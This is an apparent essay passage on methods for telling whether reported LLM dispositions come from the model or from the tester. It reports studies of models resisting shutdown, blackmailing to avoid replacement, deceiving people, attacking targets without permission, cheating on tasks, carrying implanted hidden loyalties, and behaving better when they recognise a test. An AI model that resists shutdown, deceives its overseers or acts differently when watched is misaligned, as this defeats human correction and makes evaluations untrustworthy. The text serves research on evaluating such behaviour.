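Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report Palisade's evidence from more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. They also found that the wording and placement of instructions affected the models' behavior. Yet some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put hidden instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

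*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 67 percent of the time after one attempt to clarify the instructions. With the strongest wording, which put shutdown above every other instruction, the rate was 2 percent. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own test, they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. Small differences in wording can therefore determine whether an experiment seems to find a survival drive.

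A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that the investigation had answered the wrong question. The commenter argued that a model might work out that shutdown would interfere with almost any goal, and that an explicit order could override this reasoning without removing it. One of the investigators replied that the models' attempts to follow instructions and finish a particular task fully explained the results. The investigator did not rule out a more general drive but no longer thought the test was evidence of one.

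Both can be right, because they are describing different dispositions. The models tend to avoid shutdown when it would interrupt a task and the instructions leave the priority unclear, which could be dangerous in a real deployment. The experiment gives little support to the broader claim that they value their own survival. An explorer's transcript in which a model pleads to continue could be ambiguous in the same way if the conversation also contains an unfinished story or a promise to help.

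A history that the tester invents can also cause the behavior under study. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a 2026 account of several such investigations, reports a case in which DeepSeek R1 deceived people. The investigators concluded that R1 was staying consistent with earlier behavior they had written into its history. They found that changing the prompt or environment was by far the most effective way to test an explanation, but warned that it can be hard to know what a change really altered. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* also warns that conflicting instructions and accidental nudges can produce interesting behavior that is only an artifact of the test.

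### Edits that don't fit the conversation

Testers can also edit a model's written reasoning, the text that some models produce before they act. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a fictional scenario in which a model may blackmail a company executive to avoid replacement. They collected reasoning from four models in cases where it had led to blackmail, then regenerated it 100 times from each sentence onward to measure that sentence's effect.

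Sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that the model's survival came first, had very little effect on the decision. Sentences in which the model worked out a plan had a larger effect. The researchers suggest that the talk of survival was mostly a rationalization. This doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, since a motive could influence the model without appearing in its text. But it is a good reason not to assume that a dramatic sentence caused what came after it.

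After a sentence was deleted, the model often wrote something equivalent later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept regenerating the text until the idea no longer returned, and counted the attempts. Statements about survival disappeared after about one to four attempts. If a complaint in an explorer's transcript kept returning after deletion, and the remaining text didn't prompt it, that would be better evidence of a disposition than a complaint that disappeared after the first deletion.

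The result of a replacement also depends on where the new text comes from. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models had small, inconsistent effects. Sentences that the same model had generated at that exact point had much larger effects, and in some cases prevented blackmail entirely. Sentences from elsewhere often fitted badly, and the model continued as if they weren't there or soon contradicted them. An edit that fits badly can therefore make an important part of the context look unimportant.

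Models can sometimes tell that someone has altered their earlier words. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) wrote replies in the models' names that contradicted the models' usual preferences, such as preferring blockbuster games to independent ones. When asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 percent of these replies as not its own, depending on the type of edit, and never said this of an unaltered reply. It often returned to its usual preference without mentioning that anything was wrong.

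An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models recognized that they hadn't written the text, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. Stray formatting could also reveal an edit. If a tester replaces a model's gloomy replies with cheerful ones and the gloom returns, it may be a lasting disposition, or the model may be rejecting cheerful text that doesn't sound like its own.

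A better way to replace a gloomy reply is to have the same model write many alternatives at that point in the conversation and use one that isn't gloomy. The replacement will then fit the conversation and sound like the model. The tester should report how many attempts it took, since choosing among outputs also steers the conversation. If 95 of 100 alternatives are gloomy, the model would rarely have produced the edited conversation.

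## Separating a finding from the person who found it

Editing a saved transcript can show what a model's reply depended on, but not what the model would have written to somebody else. Another person would have opened differently, reacted differently to the replies and perhaps stopped sooner. Researchers have to test the model with different people to find out how much of a behavior comes from the person who reported it.

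Psychologists faced this problem in the 1960s. Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave students ordinary rats to train in a maze, telling some that their rats came from a bright strain and others that theirs came from a dull one. The labels were random, but the "bright" rats did better. Rosenthal called such effects experimenter expectancy. Martin Orne studied participants and used the term demand characteristics for the cues from which they can infer what the experimenter hopes to find. Both ideas apply to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to slight movements its questioners didn't know they were making.

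A chat model is close to an extreme case of Orne's obliging participant, because post-training rewards it for working out what the user wants. It is easier to study than Hans in one respect, because it receives only its context, so every cue must be somewhere in that text. Hans's questioners gave their cues with their bodies, and a written record of the questions would have missed them. Even with the model's full context, though, nobody may be able to tell which words caused its behavior.

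### Lessons from ape-language research

Researchers' expectations can mislead a whole field. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) retells the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised the chimpanzee Washoe like a child, and she learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and the phrase became famous as her invention. But researchers did not estimate how often such apt pairs would occur by chance among everything else she signed.

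Herb Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for wild chimpanzees. He recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers, counted the signs and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

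Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), apply this comparison to professional researchers who study whether AI systems scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers don't want, so the problem isn't limited to amateurs. One of their examples is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and lied to the worker about being blind. The researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Because the full transcript isn't public, outsiders can't check whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

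Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers report how often a behavior occurred alongside any striking example, and compare it with a control condition. They also suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test together. Explorers and their critics could use this method to agree in advance on what counts as the behavior and as talking to the model properly.

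The history is a good reason to use better methods, but it can't show that any particular claim about a model is false. Even Terrace's result was open to an objection explorers would recognize, that the training sessions may have hidden some of what Nim could do. Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager later reported that Nim signed more spontaneously in relaxed conversation than in training sessions.

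### Crossing people with models

The most informative design has several explorers and several novices each talk to several models. Statisticians call it a crossed design because it includes every combination of person and model. It could run as follows:

1. The researchers define the behavior and write the scoring rule.
2. They hide the models' names, turn off memory and give each person the models in random order.
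3. Each person holds several separate conversations with each model, all with the same number of turns and the same rules about regenerating replies.
4. Raters score the conversations without knowing which person or model produced them.

Hiding the models' names may not be enough, because an experienced explorer might recognize a model after a few replies. The researchers should ask participants afterward which model they thought it was, and check whether those who guessed correctly got different results. Raters should see only the model's replies, because they could easily tell an explorer's messages from a novice's.

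If *y* is the score of one conversation, a simple statistical model is

y = μ + person + model + (person × model) + chance

Here μ is the average over all conversations. The person term is how far one participant's conversations differ from that average whatever the model, and the model term is how far one model's conversations differ from it whoever is talking. The interaction term, person × model, covers anything particular to one pairing, such as an explorer who gets a confession from Claude but from no other model. Chance is the variation between repeated conversations by the same pair. If participants and models are random samples, and these terms are independent, the total variation splits into four parts:

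Var(y) = Var(person) + Var(model) + Var(person × model) + Var(chance)

In an invented example, an explorer named Ana has reported that model X writes about dreading its retirement. Ben and Chloe are novices. The table shows the percentage of each person's conversations in which the model did this.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 55% |
| Ben | 10% | 8% |
| Chloe | 15% | 12% |

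How often the behavior appears depends much more on the person prompting than on the model. Ana averages 57.5 percent, Ben 9 percent and Chloe 13.5 percent, while the two models average 28.3 and 25 percent. Differences between people account for over 99 percent of the variation among the six rates, measured in squared distances from the overall average. Ana's report therefore poorly predicts what anyone else will get from model X, and what she found isn't specific to model X. She could still be right that both models have a disposition that takes skill to bring out, but the numbers would look the same if she were simply good at steering models into the behavior.

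Now suppose the results had been different.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 5% |
| Ben | 55% | 4% |
| Chloe | 50% | 6% |

Here the behavior varies with the model. The two models average 55 and 5 percent, and that difference accounts for nearly 99 percent of the variation. Ana noticed something about model X that novices also find, and her skill contributed little beyond noticing it first. But if all three participants had read the same viral transcript, they might all have steered toward the behavior it showed, and model Y might just be harder to steer. The participants should therefore differ in their expectations as well as their experience.

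Explorers' more ambitious claims predict a third pattern, in which Ana gets the behavior in 60 percent of her conversations with model X and every other rate is 5 percent. The person then accounts for 40 percent of the variation, the model for 20 percent and the interaction between them for 40 percent. The table can't show whether model X has a disposition that only Ana's approach brings out or is just easier for Ana to lead than model Y is. Models do differ in how far a partner can move them, even when the partner is another model.

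Chance affects these rates more than a table shows. If each rate comes from 50 conversations, Ben's 10 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the gap between Ben and Chloe could easily be due to chance. More conversations would narrow that margin, but they wouldn't make up for the small number of people. A thousand more conversations with Ana would measure Ana's rate very precisely but give no information about other explorers.

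A serious study would take a lot of time. If ten explorers and ten novices each held five two-hour conversations with each of four models, they would produce 400 conversations and spend 800 hours talking. Metta-Morph's conversation with Opus 4.7 lasted for days, so even two-hour conversations might be too short for the disputed behavior to appear.

### A stranger with written instructions

A much easier test is for the explorer to write a protocol and give it to a stranger. The protocol should specify the opening message, the tone, when to follow up on a remark and when to stop. The stranger should not know what the explorer expects. The horse Clever Hans could answer questions from strangers as well as from his owner, because the strangers also knew the right answer and made the same small movements, but he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

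If a stranger using the explorer's protocol gets the behavior about as often as the explorer does, the behavior doesn't depend on the explorer being present, but it may still depend on the explorer's words. A protocol that includes the question "What did your training teach you to hide?" will steer the model no matter who types it, so the tester should also try altered versions of the text.

A failed replication is harder to interpret, because the explorer could say that the stranger followed the protocol too rigidly. The excuse is plausible, since written instructions were never enough for the physicists who tried to copy a laser in Collins's study. To avoid using it only when it is convenient, the explorer can read just the stranger's messages before anyone scores the replies, and decide which conversations were good enough to count. Some messages will reveal what the model wrote, but the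 explorer can no longer reject a conversation simply because the model didn't confess.

### An explorer who expects the opposite

Explorers differ from novices in both skill and expectations, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of each. Researchers could instead keep the same explorer and change her expectations. The simplest test is to have Ana spend several conversations trying to show that model X is content with its retirement. If the model still writes about dread in half of them, her hopes are unlikely to explain it. If it readily agrees that it is content, her earlier transcripts are weak evidence that it is disposed to write about dread.

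An instruction doesn't change what Ana believes, though, and she may carry it out half-heartedly. Rosenthal and Fode's design avoids this. Researchers could give every explorer the same unnamed model and tell half of them that earlier testers found it gloomy, and the other half that they found it serene. If dread appeared in 58 percent of the first group's conversations and 54 percent of the second's, the rumor would have made little difference. If the rates were 58 and 12 percent, most of the dread would depend on what the explorers had heard. The researchers would have to deceive the participants and tell them so afterward.

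This design is the best way to resolve the ambiguous third pattern in Ana's table, because it holds skill roughly constant. If skilled explorers get the behavior whatever they expect, and novices rarely do, then the skilled explorers are finding something that is already in the model. The experiment also tests the explorers, since a false rumor should be less likely to mislead someone who responds to what the model does than someone who steers it.

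### Automated interviewers

Researchers can also replace the human interviewer with a program, such as Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a short seed instruction describing a situation. One model, the auditor, then holds a multi-turn conversation with the model under test, playing the users and simulating any software tools. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript. In the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models with each of 111 seed instructions. Anthropic says Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

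Researchers can easily keep an automated interviewer the same and change the model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes such a comparison. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the institute used Petri to simulate cybersecurity tests and recorded whether the model attacked targets without permission. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The three models did not see identical text, because the interviewer adapts to what each model writes, but an explorer's rapport with GPT-6 Astra cannot explain the difference.

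Eleos AI Research, an outside organization that assesses AI welfare, interviewed Claude Mythos Preview about its beliefs and possible experiences. According to a summary titled *Eleos AI Research*, the model was significantly less suggestible on welfare topics than Claude Opus 4. It readily wrote as if it had experiences, such as finding things frustrating, but routinely hedged. If Mythos Preview is less suggestible, its statements about frustration are better evidence of a disposition than the same statements from Opus 4. The interviewers may have asked the two models different questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

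Both comparisons varied the model, but varying the interviewer is just as important. The persona drift that Lu and colleagues found is hard to attribute to one interviewer's habits because it appeared with three different models playing the user, though those models may share some habits. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compares ten models using two auditors and three judges. With more than one auditor, researchers can estimate the interviewer's contribution, as long as they also look at each auditor's results separately.

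An automated interviewer can still be biased, because a person writes its seed instructions. An instruction to explore whether a model resents its makers contains a suspicion that the interviewer can pass on. But because the suspicion is written down, a researcher can reverse it, run the same number of conversations with instructions that suggest the model is content, and compare how often the model expresses resentment. This takes only some computing time, whereas changing a human explorer's expectations takes an elaborate deception.

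Some automated interviewers are built to steer. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to search for prompts that bring out a chosen behavior. A successful search shows only that a suitable prompt exists. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, later added a requirement that the prompts be realistic, which excludes tricks such as asking the model to repeat a sentence. According to the lab's description on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, agents learn to write these prompts, and the researchers use them to calculate a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model shows the behavior. Because the result is a lower bound, a high value is informative, but a low value may mean that the agent searched badly.

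### Interviewers and planted habits

Models already exist for testing whether an interviewer can find a planted behavior. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalties or opposition to AI regulation. The models don't disclose these behaviors when asked. The researchers used them to study which tools best help an automated investigator, but the same models could be used to test human interviewers.

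A test of explorers' skill would have to include models without implanted behaviors. Suppose an explorer examines ten models with an implanted loyalty and ten without, and reports a hidden loyalty in all twenty. That explorer has found every real case but has shown no skill. Another explorer, who finds eight of the ten real cases and wrongly reports a loyalty in one unaltered model, has shown impressive skill. Explorers' transcripts usually contain only the positive findings, so readers can't count the false ones.

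Success on AuditBench would be good evidence that an explorer can notice things in general, but weaker evidence that any particular report about Opus 4.7 is right, because planted habits may be easier or harder to find than the ones explorers care about.

### Scored predictions

An explorer who can't explain their knowledge can still use it to predict how a model will behave. To test this, researchers would take a model that no participant has talked to and write perhaps a hundred questions about it, such as "Will it mention its own retirement in most replies to this opening?" Explorers, novices and critics would each assign a probability to every answer. A program would sample the replies only after everyone had made their predictions, so the explorers could not steer them.

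The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score. For *N* forecasts, where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 for something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. If the event that got a forecast of 0.8 doesn't happen, the score is 0.64, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. People also can't expect to improve their score by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance expects a score of 0.21 by forecasting 0.7, and 0.30 by forecasting certainty.

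An explorer's score should be compared with what others could achieve without exploring the model. Suppose only 10 percent of the behaviors on the list occur. Someone who knows nothing else about the model but forecasts 0.1 every time will score 0.09. An explorer who scores 0.12 has done better than someone who forecasts 0.5 every time, who would score 0.25, but worse than the person who always forecasts 0.1. The fair test is whether explorers beat both that constant forecast and a group of novices who have read the same public information about the model's predecessors.

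Explorers may object that a list of short openings tests the wrong knowledge. They should therefore help write the questions, including ones about long, friendly conversations. Other people or programs should hold those conversations, because an explorer who predicts what a model will write to them can make the prediction come true. New model releases offer regular opportunities to test forecasts, since a dated forecast can't be revised after the first screenshots of strange behavior appear.

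Good forecasts would establish that explorers know how models behave, which is much of what they claim, but would not establish what the behavior means. Two explorers could both predict that a model will write about loneliness in 70 percent of long conversations. They would get the same score even if one predicted it because she thinks the model is lonely and the other because he thinks loneliness is a common theme in fiction.

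### When the test is an interlocutor too

Explorers have a good reply to the demand for controlled tests, which is that a standard test also influences the model. It adds text in a recognizable style to the context, and a model may respond to it as a test, just as it responds to an explorer as an explorer. On this view, critics who prefer benchmark results have replaced the explorer's influence with the test's.

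This argument is much stronger for recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without writing that it was, and expects later versions always to be aware of them unless OpenAI changes course.

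A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) uses *evaluation invariance* to mean how far a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Low evaluation invariance is a kind of interlocutor dependence. In 43 percent of automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's judge found internal signs of test awareness linked to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But as cheema complains, the system card gives little idea of whether the model's choices got better or worse, or by how much.

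Two experiments suggest that recognizing a test can make a model behave better. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to recognizing tests, and that misaligned behavior then increased in some cases. The model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test awareness explained only part of its good results. A talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment on written reasoning, where removing passages about being tested made covert behavior more common.

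*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simpler experiment. Models were given a task on which they often take a forbidden shortcut, with or without an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the 27-point drop from one sentence is as large as many of the effects that critics attribute to explorers.

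The damage is greatest for reassuring results. Transformer reports that Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Bad behavior in a test is harder to dismiss, though a model that recognizes a simulation might also attack simulated targets because nothing is at stake. For unauthorized cyberattacks, AISI could point to real incidents involving AI systems.

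The reply gives less support to explorers' own findings. If a model can recognize a benchmark, it can presumably also recognize a long, tender conversation about machine consciousness, which is now a familiar kind of text. A model that behaves unusually well for examiners may write unusually sadly for explorers. Both behaviors would then be poor guides to how it treats someone who wants help with a tax form.

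A crossed design can address the explorers' distrust of the standard test if it treats the test as one more interviewer. Researchers would compare the test's results with those from explorers, novices and ordinary use. Suppose dread appears in 50 percent of explorers' conversations, 45 percent of long ordinary conversations on the same subject and 2 percent of test conversations. The test is then the outlier, and the explorers were right to distrust it. If dread appeared in only 3 percent of the ordinary conversations, the explorers' results would be the outlier.

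The row for ordinary use is the hardest to fill, because a conversation that researchers set up may look like a test. One approach is to start from real work, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra when it ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from its coding agent, Codex. This is much closer to real use than an invented dilemma. With users' permission, a company could do something similar with long personal conversations by generating new replies to real users' messages. Outsiders usually lack the data for this.

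The designs that take fewer resources differ in how exposed they are to test recognition. A stranger who follows an explorer's protocol in an ordinary chat program probably looks like any other user, so the risk there is small. It is greatest with automated interviewers, because the model can notice that the user is simulated. Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic in the January 2026 version, which reduced how often models recognized them but did not eliminate the problem. For forecasts, the risk depends on which contexts the researchers sample. If all hundred questions concern benchmark prompts, an explorer who understands only how a model talks to people late at night will do badly, even though what they know may be true.
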